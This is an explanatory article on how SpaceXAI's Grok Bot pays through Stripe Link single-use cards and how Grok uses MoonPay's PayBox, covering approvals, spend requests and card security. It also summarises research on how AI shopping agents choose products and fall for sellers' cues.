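# Purchases and crypto trades through SpaceXAI's Grok Bot and Grok

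## What Grok Bot is and how it came to spend money

On 28 August 2026 Grok Bot, an AI agent from the American company SpaceXAI, became able to pay for online purchases for users in the United States. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in other software, such as finding a shirt in an online shop and filling in the checkout form. Grok Bot pays with a single-use card, a card number that works for one approved purchase, so the agent never receives the number of the user's own card. The cards come from Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe. On 31 August MoonPay, a crypto-payments company, connected its wallet PayBox to Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Grok users could then buy and swap cryptocurrency in a chat, lend it for interest, and book flights and restaurant tables.

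Grok and Grok Bot are separate products with separate apps. According to the companies' published instructions, Grok Bot uses the Link wallet and Grok uses the PayBox wallet. Almost everything about a payment, including who approves it, how they approve it and who can reverse it, depends on which wallet was used. SpaceXAI has also called itself SpaceXSI since October 2026.

### Bots that share a computer

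A Grok Bot user creates one or more "Bots", gives each a name and a job, and sends them work by text message. SpaceXAI first built the product for its own staff. The jobs described in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) are office jobs, such as updating a sales database from call notes, processing invoices that arrive in Gmail, and reproducing a software bug and filing the ticket. SpaceXAI added shopping 17 days after the launch.

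A Bot has a computer, which a chat window lacks. Cursor's *Grok Bot* describes a persistent cloud computer, meaning a machine in a data center that keeps its files and logins between tasks, with a browser and a terminal for typed commands. Once the user has signed a Bot in to a website, the Bot can use the site through the browser much as a person would. If a service offers a plugin, a ready-made connection for software, the Bot uses that instead. Cursor's marketplace lists a plugin for Link that can obtain a card and read the user's balances and transactions.

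The machine is in the cloud, so the Bot keeps working when the user closes the app or the laptop. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) explains that the designers wanted an agent that outlasts any single chat session. A user can ask for a pair of headphones in the morning, put the phone away, and hear from the Bot when there is something to approve.

According to SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions*, the company assigns one computer to each user, and all of that user's Bots share its files, browser sessions and logins. Each Bot gets only its own screen, and the company warns customers not to use separate Bots as a security boundary. Its marketing is less precise about this, as *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) describes each Bot as running "on its own computer in the cloud", and the current product page, *Meet Grok Bot*, repeats the idea. Someone who creates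 a "shopping Bot" to keep purchases away from a "work Bot" has therefore separated little besides the conversations, which affects the risk of theft and leaks.

Users cannot choose which AI model does their shopping, or see which one did. Grok Bot picks a model for each task, and SpaceXAI states that the model may come from another company; its FAQ mentions Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Two purchases made a minute apart may therefore involve different models. A test of how well Grok Bot shops measures the product as a whole and is weak evidence about SpaceXAI's own models.

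### SpaceX, X and Cursor

Elon Musk's AI company xAI announced the Grok chatbot in November 2023, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to the news archive of SpaceXSI (2026). xAI took the name SpaceXAI on 6 July. It also owns the social network X, according to Gizmodo's (2026) report on the name change.

On 4 October Musk announced another new name for the company, SpaceXSI. President Trump had been urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's website now uses the new name, even in the headlines of posts from September, but the press has been slower to adopt it.

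Cursor makes a popular AI tool for programmers. In July, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* (Peers) called the company a "soon-to-be subsidiary" of SpaceX. InfoQ (2026) reported that SpaceX completed the purchase shortly before Grok Bot appeared.

Users sign in to Grok Bot with an account from Cursor, SpaceXAI's sister company. Grok Bot's computers run in Cursor's cloud, and Cursor's privacy settings determine whether the company may train models on the user's data. Users can't delete a Grok Bot account without also deleting their Cursor account.

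Cursor, SpaceXAI, X, Apple or Google may bill the customer for the subscription, depending on the plan and where the customer bought it, according to Cursor's *Plans and billing*. The payment for the headphones is separate and goes through Link to the shop, so a subscription refund doesn't affect it.

### The Grok chatbot and its connectors

Grok is the chat app available at grok.com, on phones and inside X. Grigera Naón (2026), in *X’s AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto*, calls it X's "native chatbot". SpaceXAI says that Grok and Grok Bot are not the same, and that a usage limit in the Grok app is unrelated to Grok Bot. The two are easy to confuse because users can also message their Bots in X's chat service, or tag @bot under a post on X to hand that post to a Bot.

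Both Grok and Grok Bot can carry out tasks for a user. Since July, Grok has been able to run a job on a schedule or whenever an email arrives. Since May, it has also had connectors, which link an AI assistant to an outside service and let it use the service's functions, such as searching a mailbox or preparing a payment. Google Play's *Grok* page advertises connections to more than 20 apps, including Gmail and Notion. The main difference is that a Bot has a whole computer and can try almost any website, while Grok reaches a service like PayBox through a connector.

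MoonPay's *PayBox Comes to Grok, Bringing Payments to More AI Conversations* (2026) instructs users to add PayBox at grok.com as a custom connector, since it is not on Grok's ready-made list, and then authorize it through OAuth. OAuth is a standard way to give one service access to another without sharing a password. The user signs in on PayBox's own page, and Grok receives permission to use certain functions.

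Grok can prepare a transaction after that, but the user must approve it with a passkey before any money moves. A passkey is a login key that stays on the user's device and is unlocked with their face, fingerprint or device code.

Discussions of PayBox often mention self-custodial wallets and stablecoins. A self-custodial wallet is a crypto wallet from which only the owner can authorize transfers, and no bank or exchange can make or reverse them. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. PYUSD and Circle's USDC are examples.

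It is unclear whether the PayBox connector also works in Grok Bot. MoonPay's announcement covers only Grok, and SpaceXAI's FAQ for Grok Bot does not mention PayBox. Grok Bot does have connectors, so nothing in its design obviously rules PayBox out, and MoonPay may add it. But the two apps are separate, and a user who connects PayBox at grok.com should not expect to find it in Grok Bot. Nor should users assume that Link works in Grok, since Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* lists Grok Bot but not Grok.

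### From Link's agent wallet to Grok Bot 1.0

Both wallets existed before SpaceXAI's products could use them. The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

- 29 April: Stripe opens Link to agents. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, explains the idea: an agent with the user's permission can ask Link for a one-time card, which draws on the cards and bank accounts already in the user's wallet.
- 23 July: MoonPay unveils PayBox for the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, as Roberts (2026), in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*, reports.
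- 11 August: SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as a beta, on desktop computers and iOS, for subscribers to three expensive plans (SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium).
- 21 August: SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the remaining Cursor Teams plans gain access, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026). The cheaper SuperGrok and Cursor Pro follow by 26 August.
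- 28 August: Grok Bot starts paying through Link for US users. The matching desktop version, 0.30.0, adds steps for approving and denying virtual cards, according to the release notes in Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Bot Desktop Stable* (2026).
- 31 August: PayBox arrives in Grok, its third AI platform by the count of The Paypers.
- 2 September: the installation guide adds Linux, a change that Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded. Large companies get access the next day.
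- 12 October: SpaceXAI introduces The X Subscription, a single plan for Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X's premium features.
- 2 November: Grok Bot leaves beta with SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), which is mostly about sharing Bots within a team and bringing them into Slack and Microsoft Teams.

Bots were already spending money before 28 August. One of the jobs SpaceXAI had advertised a week earlier was a "website builder" that designs a site, buys the domain name and puts the site online. The company did not explain how that Bot paid. Presumably it used a card saved in an account the user had signed it in to, since a Bot with a browser and a live login can click a "buy" button.

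To pay through Link, a Bot must first send a spend request, which Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* defines as a request to spend a specific amount at a specific seller. Link provides a card for that purchase only after the user approves. This is an improvement on a saved card, but it does not disable cards the user has saved at other shops, and the Bot can still reach the user's accounts there through its browser.

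Getting access is much easier than it was in August. New customers now start on The X Subscription, which includes Grok Bot in its Premium ($30 a month), Super ($100) and Ultra ($200) plans, but not in Free or Plus. People with older paid Cursor plans keep their access, and most SuperGrok subscribers can link their subscription to a Cursor account. They cannot undo the link themselves, so the choice of account matters. By mid-November the app ran on macOS, Windows, Linux, iPhones and iPads with iOS or iPadOS 18 or later, and phones with Android 9 or later.

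Users also pay for the Bot's work. Each plan includes a weekly usage allowance, and a long product search uses some of it, as any other task would. On the X subscription, Grok, Grok Bot and Cursor share one allowance. Customers on older Cursor plans can set a monthly cap on extra usage, but this doesn't limit what the Bot spends on purchases. Cursor also warns that the cap does not stop a Bot in the middle of a run, so the usage bill can end up somewhat above it.

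It is less clear which countries' users can pay through Grok Bot. SpaceXAI opened purchases to users in the United States. In September Stripe offered agent payments to customers in the US and Canada, who could buy from sellers elsewhere. Link now makes its agent wallet available to people who created their Link accounts in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore, and a later change of address does not change the country that counts. This list covers every agent that uses the wallet, but Link warns that a payment method's eligibility can also depend on the agent platform, so a Link account opened in Tokyo is not guaranteed to work with Grok Bot.

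Grigera Naón describes PayBox in Grok as available globally and says it can be used to earn interest on USDC. In ChatGPT and Claude, MoonPay does not offer its crypto lending feature to users in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union or Australia. Grigera Naón does not say whether the same limits apply in Grok.

### Rival ways for agents to pay

Neither integration gave SpaceXAI its own payment system, and competitors can offer much the same thing. According to Stripe, Meta's personal agent, Muse, also uses the Link wallet, paying with the user's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link and with a single-use card elsewhere, and the user approves the total in the chat. PayBox was available in Claude and ChatGPT before it came to Grok. The card networks started earlier. Grigera Naón dates both Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's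 Agent Pay to April 2025. Visa's program gives agents a substitute for the card number, much as Link does, and Mastercard's lets verified agents buy within rules that the customer sets. A month later, the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for a web service in stablecoins as part of requesting it. x402 works only with sellers who have adopted it, whereas online shops that take cards already have a form where an agent can enter a single-use card's number. This is probably why a general-purpose agent like Grok Bot began with cards.

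## Telling the agent what to buy and checking its choice

Grok Bot works out what the user wants from a chat message, searches in its browser, compares what it finds, picks an item with a size and a delivery option, and goes to the shop's checkout. It sends Link a spend request only after it reaches the checkout. If a page needs details such as an address or a phone number, the Bot can show a form in the chat and copy the answers onto the page, according to SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*.

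The user has the most control at this early stage, because the approval at the end covers only the proposed amount, according to Link. Link also warns customers that they are responsible for the purchase even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed them. Link's sample request, "Buy a large blue shirt from SSense", specifies the size, color and shop, but leaves the agent to decide on the price, the fabric and which blue shirt to buy.

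### Writing the instruction

Someone who wants trail-running shoes could send Grok Bot an instruction like this:

> Find me new men's trail-running shoes for wet, rocky paths, in US size 10.5, standard width. The total must be under $140, including tax and delivery to my home address by December 18. Buy one pair from REI, Zappos or the maker's own site, not from a third-party seller. I must be able to return them for a refund for at least 30 days. Don't accept a membership, subscription or add-on. Compare at least three pairs, with a link, the full price and the return terms for each, and recommend the cheapest that meets all of this. If none does, buy nothing and tell me. Otherwise, put the pair in the cart, show me the cart, and wait for my reply before you request payment.

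This is long for a text message, but each part rules out a purchase that a shorter request would allow:

| Detail in the instruction | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|
| Men's, US 10.5, standard width | A women's, British or wide 10.5 |
| For wet, rocky paths | A light shoe with "trail" in its name and little grip |
| Under $140 with tax and delivery | A $135 pair that comes to $155 at the checkout |
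| By December 18, to the home address | A bargain that ships in January, or goes to an old address |
| Named shops, no third-party sellers | A counterfeit, or a deal from a shop that doesn't exist |
| A refund for at least 30 days | A final-sale pair, or one that earns only store credit |
| One pair, no membership or add-on | A duplicate, or a free-shipping trial that renews |
| If none does, buy nothing | A near miss that the user never agreed to |
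| Wait before requesting payment | A payment request for shoes the user hasn't seen |

The stopping point follows SpaceXAI's advice to tell a Bot what it may do and where it must stop. The company lists purchases among the actions that need an explicit boundary. An instruction like this covers one purchase, while standing rules apply to every task.

There is good evidence that spelling out requirements helps. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven AI models on 662 shopping tasks. On average, the models got 51.8% of tasks right when a request left at most one requirement unstated, 36.1% when it left out two, and 27.2% when it left out three or more. The total number of requirements did much less harm. The models did better on tasks with 11 or more (43.4%) than on tasks with eight or nine (34.8%), so a user has little reason to keep the list short.

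The agent also may not ask about missing information. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 0.3 questions per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked 3.8.

### What to check before approving

It is better to check the cart than the Bot's description of it, since an agent that misread the size on the product page will probably repeat the error in its summary. The user can open Agent Computer, the part of the app for viewing and controlling the Bot's machine, and look at the shop's page directly. For the shoes, the things to check are:

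- Item and variant. The model, size, width and color should all match. Last year's version of a shoe often has almost the same name.
- Seller. On a marketplace, the name beside "sold by" can differ from the name of the site.
- Quantity. The cart may still hold something from an earlier attempt.
- Delivery. This means the address and the arrival date, and also the shipping speed, which a shop may have preset to an expensive option.
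- Total. The figure should include tax, delivery and fees, and it should agree with the amount in the spend request.
- Subscriptions. Look for "subscribe and save" boxes, free trials, memberships and warranties that the shop has ticked in advance.

Return terms are harder to check because shops often don't publish them clearly enough. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether merchants' published pages could settle concrete sets of buyer's requirements, such as total cost and return terms. In the pilot, no set of requirements could be confirmed as met, because every merchant left either a total or a refund term undetermined. So if a Bot reports that it couldn't confirm the 30-day refund, it may well be right, and the user has to ask the shop or pick another one.

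SpaceXAI advises users not to approve any action whose target or effect they can't identify, and to ask the Bot for a plain explanation or a draft first. It also says that an approval does not reverse work the Bot has already done.

### How well AI agents choose

Visa tested 22 AI models from 12 labs on 15 shopping challenges, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance, and published the results on 5 November 2026. Another AI agent played the customer (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). It had a list of needs, such as a TV that works with a child's games console and has a 30-day return window, but it volunteered only some of them, so the shopping agent had to find out the rest. According to Visa (2026), a model that chose a suitable product could still fail if it had not learned enough to justify the choice, and it was supposed to buy nothing when no product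 fit.

The models passed 57.2% of the attempts overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Roberts reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse agents shared first place, with a Claude agent third at 76% and an OpenAI agent sixth at 64%. This range matters to Grok Bot users because they can't tell which model is shopping for them. The test is deliberately hard because the customer holds information back. Someone who sends the long shoe instruction should get better results than these averages, though nobody has measured how much better for Grok Bot.

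*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes an agent choose one of several suitable products, which Visa's benchmark doesn't show. The researchers showed an agent eight real Amazon listings, in two rows of four, in a simulated shop called ACES and asked it to buy one for a typical person. They shuffled the positions at random, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They did this 500 times in each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

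Because the changes were random, the researchers could estimate what each one did to the agent's choice. They used a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score *U*, a weighted sum of its features. The probability that the agent picks product *j* is exp(*U*<sub>j</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For example, GPT-4.1's weight on the star rating was 8.3, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 to a product's score. That multiplies the odds of a purchase by about 2.3, which raises a 10% chance to about 20%. The table gives the new probability for a product that starts at 10%. The price row uses the published price weights in the same formula.

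| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

All of these effects go in a sensible direction, but some of the sizes are odd. When GPT-4.1 chose the product, a seller rated 0.1 stars higher could charge 67% more and keep the same share of sales. Few people would pay that much for the difference between 4.5 and 4.6 stars. A shopper can guard against this by telling the Bot to choose the cheaper product when ratings are close.

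Position on the page also had a large effect, and all three models favored the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up from the bottom row offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset a price increase of about 17%. GPT-4.1 also favored the leftmost column, and Claude the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced this bias. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some position bias remained. The newest models made almost no mistakes when given a firm requirement, such as a budget, a color or a brand.

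Later evidence on the effect of option order is more reassuring. In a shopping test from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% normally and 94% when the researchers manipulated the order. But the paper also found that marketing language and claims of authority or popularity made models less reliable.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase such claims can offset. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six of the sentences and framings they tried led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price increase needed to cancel that effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%,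 or about $2 to $28 on a $130 pair of shoes. A popularity claim can be real information, so the premium isn't all waste, but the seller writes the sentence and the agent may have no way to check it. In thesis experiments with OpenAI's Operator framework, Shulman also found that popularity claims could lead an agent to choose a more expensive product with the same rating.

Besides praising themselves, sellers can offer fake deals. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Only Claude Opus never bought one. This is the best argument for naming acceptable shops in the instruction. Malicious text that tries to take over the agent is a separate danger.

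More choice can also make an agent's decisions worse. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and contractors. It measured consumer welfare, the value of the needs an agent met minus the price it paid. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Asking the agent to compare three to five pairs from named shops is probably safer than asking it to search the whole web.

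The same study found that models accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Yet the leading models showed little bias toward businesses at the top of the search results, unlike the agents in ACES. The study used a text list of three identical businesses, while ACES used a web page with eight products, so position bias may depend on how the agent sees the options. The first-offer result matters less for a normal online shop, where all the prices are already on the page. It would matter if a user asked Grok Bot to email several sellers for quotes. The user should then tell the Bot to wait for all the replies, or until a fixed deadline, before it chooses.

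It is hard to say how much of this applies to Grok Bot, because the ACES, Magentic Marketplace and *A Cue's Hidden Price* experiments included no Grok model, and Roberts doesn't name one among Visa's leaders. Many of the models tested are also old, and such results can change quickly. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The exact numbers for 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to a purchase in December 2026. Agents' general tendency to overvalue things a seller or a shop controls seems more likely to last, since it also appears in this year's tests.

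### Musk's promise of the best deal

On 31 August, Elon Musk posted that Grok Bot would make purchases and also "find & negotiate the best deal", according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Can Now Buy Things Online* (2026). He gave no date.

An agent can plausibly find the best deal when the savings are large. Allouah and colleagues gave agents a set of identical products, one of them cheaper. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest about 9% of the time when the difference was small. Older models did far worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a 1% discount in more than 63% of trials, but a 10% discount cut the errors sharply. An agent that searches four shops may well find a better price than a person who looks at one, but it can still miss the best deal available, and the user can't easily tell when it has.

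Negotiation is harder to assess because most online shops have fixed prices. SpaceXAI's own *Setting Grok Bot loose on procurement* describes the main public example, "Haggle Bot", which reviews what the company pays its suppliers. It has found more than $100,000 in savings, but $99,882 of that came from two audits of unused software, so bargaining contributed little to the total.

In Haggle Bot's most striking result, the price of an office technology order fell 58%, from $14,629 to $6,143. The Bot compared prices at Amazon, Costco, Uline and Walmart, then drafted an email asking the company's Amazon representative for discounts. It could also look for equivalents from other brands, and it built a spreadsheet in which staff could adjust quantities. SpaceXAI doesn't report how much each step saved, so most of the 58% could come from buying fewer or cheaper items. Someone buying a pair of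 shoes also has no Amazon representative to ask for a discount. Haggle Bot needed approval before it sent anything to a supplier, and staff still revise its emails.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had AI agents bargain over real consumer products, one as the buyer and one as the seller. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), which reviews work on such negotiations, reports large performance gaps between models, along with overspending and unreasonable deals. A buyer using a weak model could do worse by haggling than by paying the listed price.

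No independent test of Grok Bot's shopping appears to exist as of early December 2026. The public record consists of SpaceXAI's own descriptions and of demonstrations such as one that Whole Mars Catalog posted on X on 28 August. A useful test would repeat the same requests many times and compare the final totals with what a careful person could find. A user buying a pair of shoes can do a rough version by searching for the same pair at two other shops before approving the payment.

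## Paying with a single-use card from Stripe Link

Suppose Grok Bot has put the trail-running shoes in the cart, and the user has checked the cart and agreed to buy them. The Bot asks Link to cover the total, the user approves the request, and Link creates a card number that the Bot enters in the shop's payment form. Link reserves the money on the user's own card and makes the final charge once the purchase goes through.

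Stripe documents these steps in detail for developers whose agents use the wallet. SpaceXAI has published far less about Grok Bot's version. The 28 August announcement, which zakariasson (2026) shared on X, contained little more than instructions for users to connect Link and have their Bot shop for them.

### Connecting a Link account

A user connects Link once, and can do it during the first purchase. For Grok Bot, Link tells users to download the app, ask the agent to buy something, and choose Link as the payment option. The user then goes through four steps:

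1. Sign in to Link or create an account.
2. Enter identification information and payment details.
3. Set up a passkey.
4. Authorize the connection between the agent and the account.

The last step uses OAuth, the same kind of sign-in that connects PayBox to Grok. Stripe's *Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet* lists the permissions that an agent can request. The essential one lets the agent create spend requests and collect the resulting cards or tokens. Another gives it the customer's name and email address for filling in checkout forms. Three more let it see the customer's connected financial accounts, their balances and their transaction history.

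Buying shoes requires none of those last three. The Link plugin for Grok Bot can read balances and transactions, so the consent screen is worth reading carefully. A customer can grant some permissions and refuse others.

After the user agrees, Link gives the agent an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. Each token represents one customer, according to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*. In Stripe's sample the token lasts an hour, but the agent's maker can renew it automatically, so the user doesn't have to reconnect for every purchase. The agent can use the token to request money, but Link won't release any without the user's approval unless the user has already approved a budget.

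A Link account can have several agents connected at once. To remove one, the user opens Connected Apps in the Link app, selects the agent and taps Disconnect. Any spend requests and card numbers the agent still has will then expire.

### Three ways to pay a seller

Before it sends a spend request, the agent has to find out how the seller takes payment. Link can supply three different credentials, meaning pieces of data that authorize a payment:

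| What the agent finds | Credential | How the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary card form | Single-use card | It enters the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address |
| A supported Stripe checkout that accepts Link | Link Pay Token | It puts the token in a hidden field on the page |
| A paid service for software, with no checkout page | Shared payment token | It sends the token to the seller's system |

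The single-use card is the default. It has the same details as any other card, so an agent can use it in a shop's existing payment form, and the shop doesn't have to join Link or change its website. Stripe's *Link CLI*, the guide to a command-line tool that lets agents use the wallet, states that the card works anywhere, including at sellers that don't use Stripe. However, the agent still has to reach the form, and some shops block automated browsers. Link may also restrict certain categories of goods.

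An agent filling in a card form has to type into many fields and can make a mistake in any of them. A Link Pay Token avoids most of this typing. Supported Stripe checkouts contain a block of code, hidden from human shoppers, with a field for the token and an identifier for the seller's Stripe account. The agent copies the identifier into its spend request. Once the user approves, the agent inserts the token, and a single saved card labeled with the customer's email address replaces the card form. The token also supplies the billing and shipping addresses. If the field or the identifier is missing, Stripe tells developers to request an ordinary card. It is unclear how many of the businesses that accept Link have the hidden field at their checkouts.

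The shared payment token is for sellers whose customers are programs, such as a data service that charges for each request. Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* explains that these sellers answer an unpaid request with the web's status code 402 ("payment required") and a description of what to pay. The Link tool reads the description, creates a spend request, gets the customer's approval and pays with the token. This resembles x402, which uses the same status code, but Link can pay only if the seller's answer lists Stripe as a payment method. Stripe's *Creating Payment Credentials*, which contains instructions for AI agents, tells them not to continue if it doesn't.

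Grok Bot probably pays with the single-use card. The release notes that Tech Dev Notes recorded for desktop version 0.30.0 mention virtual cards, another name for single-use card numbers. In its announcement about Meta's Muse, Stripe says only that Link's agent wallet "helps power" payments for Grok Bot. The Bot may also be able to use the two tokens, but neither Stripe nor SpaceXAI has confirmed this.

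### What a spend request contains

Stripe's documentation includes a sample request for a pair of running shoes that cost $120 plus $11 for shipping, for a total of $131. Link takes amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so the agent writes the total in cents, as 13100. An entry of 131 would mean $1.31.

| Field | When the agent must include it | Stripe's shoe example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Always | 13100 |
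| Description | Always, with at least 100 characters | What the customer is buying, where, and how they chose it |
| Seller's name | For a single-use card | Example Store |
| Seller's web address | For a single-use card | The running-shoes page at example.com |
| Line items | Optional | Running Shoes, one at 12000 |
| Subtotal, shipping and total | Optional | 12000 + 1100 = 13100 |
| Currency | Optional | Omitted, so US dollars |
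| Payment method | Optional | Omitted, so the customer's default |

The customer reads the description when deciding whether to approve. Stripe's sample has two sentences and 135 characters. The first sentence names the shoes and the website, but Link would reject a description with only that sentence because it has just 48 characters. The second says that the customer picked the shoes after comparing three options with a shopping assistant.

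Even so, the sample omits the size and color, so a customer could approve the $131 without noticing that the agent had chosen a size 9. The line items have optional fields for a longer description, a product code, a picture and a link, any of which could help. A Grok Bot user could ask the Bot to put the size, color and delivery date in the description, though SpaceXAI doesn't document how much control users have over that text.

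The sample has no sales tax either. An 8% tax on the shoes would add $9.60 and bring the total to $140.60, which would exceed both the card's limit and the $140 limit in the shoe instruction. Stripe tells agents to find the final total, with shipping and tax, before they create a spend request. Some shops don't show the total until they have the card details, so the agent may need a second approval for a larger amount.

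The agent supplies all of these details for a card purchase, so a spend request is no substitute for checking the cart.

Stripe also supports a more reliable method for sellers that have adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard way for software to search for products and check out. According to Stripe's *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol*, the seller's system returns the cart's items, taxes and total. The agent must compare these with what the buyer expects and stop if anything differs. A shop with only a card form can't provide these details to the agent in this way.

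Users with several cards in Link should tell the Bot which one to use. If the Bot doesn't choose a card, Link uses the default payment method or, failing that, the first eligible one. A card that works in an ordinary Link checkout may be ineligible for an agent's purchase.

Stripe recommends one more optional field, an idempotency key, which is a unique label for a purchase attempt. If the connection fails just after the agent requests $131, Link may or may not have received the request, so the agent sends it again with the same key. If Link already has a request with that key, it returns its original response, and the user doesn't get two requests for the same shoes.

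### Approving the charge

Hill describes a notification that takes the user to the request in Link, on the web or in the phone app. The agent can also show the user a link to the approval page. The user confirms with a passkey, Face ID or Touch ID. Link doesn't accept a password for this step because the step is meant to ensure that a human approves the purchase.

This separation is valuable with Grok Bot because the bot can press "buy" at any shop where the user has signed it in. The bot shouldn't be able to approve its own spend request, because the passkey is on the user's device.

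It is less clear what the user sees in the Grok Bot app. SpaceXAI's changelog describes an amount to allow or deny. The release notes for version 0.30.0 list "approved", "denied" and "needs auth" among the possible outcomes. "Needs auth" suggests that the app can send a user to Link to confirm their identity, but it could also refer to a check by the user's bank. Link lets an agent's maker put some of the process in its own app, as Meta does with Muse.

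Grok Bot users may also get a separate approval request from Auto Review, which uses another AI model to check the Bot's actions before they run. If the check flags an action as needing the user's permission, the Bot shows an approval card, which is a chat message with buttons. For the shoes, a user might therefore approve the Bot's use of the checkout in the chat and the $131 payment elsewhere.

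The "Always allow" button on an Auto Review card saves a rule that lets similar actions run without approval. Nothing in Link's documentation suggests that such a rule could replace Link's own approval. Still, "Allow once" is safer for a purchase, since the next shop may be very different.

### What the agent can and can't see

After the user approves, the agent can retrieve the single-use card. Stripe's sample includes a Visa number, a security code, an expiry date, a billing name and address, and the time the card stops working. The agent enters the payment details in the shop's form and submits the order.

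Link hides the user's real card or bank account number from the agent and the shop. Both still see the temporary card number, because the agent needs it to pay and the shop needs it to charge the card. Link's promise in its FAQ that it never shares "payment details" with agents or merchants is therefore true only of the user's underlying accounts.

The agent can also see some personal information. It receives the billing address with the card and can look up the shipping addresses saved in Link. It can list the user's saved cards and bank accounts too, so it can select one by its identifier.

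The card works only once, so its number would be of little use to a thief after the purchase, but a thief who got it earlier could spend with it. Stripe warns agents that card numbers "grant real spending power" and that a leak could lead to charges the user can't reverse. Link can restrict a card by amount, currency and seller, which makes a stolen number less useful, but Stripe doesn't publicly document how strictly it enforces the restriction to one seller.

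The card number can leak through the agent's own records. If the agent runs a command that prints the number, that output usually goes into the AI model's conversation, which the agent's maker may store in transcripts and logs.

Stripe therefore advises developers of hosted agents, which run on a company's servers, to save the card details to a file. The command then prints only the file's location and the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date. A small program can copy the card number from the file to the payment form without showing it to the AI model. The tool sets the file's permissions so that only the computer account that created it can read it.

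This is stricter than Stripe's early instructions, which told agents to retrieve the full card directly and mask the number when showing it to the user. Link now leaves out the card details by default when an agent checks on a spend request.

SpaceXAI hasn't published which method Grok Bot uses. The file permissions may protect less than they would elsewhere, because all of a user's Bots share the files on one cloud computer. A second Bot might be able to read a card file that the first one left behind. Deleting the file after the payment would reduce that risk.

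### The hold, the final charge and the record

When a user buys something with a single-use card, the shop charges that card, and Link charges the user's own card or bank account.

When the user approves the $131, Link places an authorization hold for that amount on the user's payment method. The hold reserves the money without completing the charge. On a debit card, it can reduce how much the user can still spend that day. Once the agent completes the purchase, Link authorizes the actual cost.

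The original hold and the final charge can differ slightly. If shipping came to $8 instead of $11, the user should end up paying $128 for the shoes. Link doesn't state how quickly the original hold disappears, so a banking app may show the $131 hold for a while, or perhaps both amounts.

Some shops reserve the money when they receive an order and collect it later. Link gives them up to seven days, during which the charge appears as pending. If the shop doesn't collect the payment in that time, the authorization expires and the user pays nothing. A shop that charges on dispatch and takes 10 days to ship could miss the deadline, so it makes sense to tell the Bot to buy only items that are in stock.

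The purchase appears on the user's bank statement as "LINK*" followed by the seller's name, or as the seller's name alone, depending on the type of payment. The Link app lists the completed transaction under Activity. Its transaction history also has a log of the agent's actions, which could help the user find out why an item came in the wrong size.

The shop's order confirmation is also worth keeping, because Link warns that an approved spend request doesn't prove that the shop received the money or created an order. For developers, Stripe distinguishes between a request that the user has "approved", a payment that the agent has "submitted" and a payment that has "succeeded", and only "succeeded" means that the payment went through.

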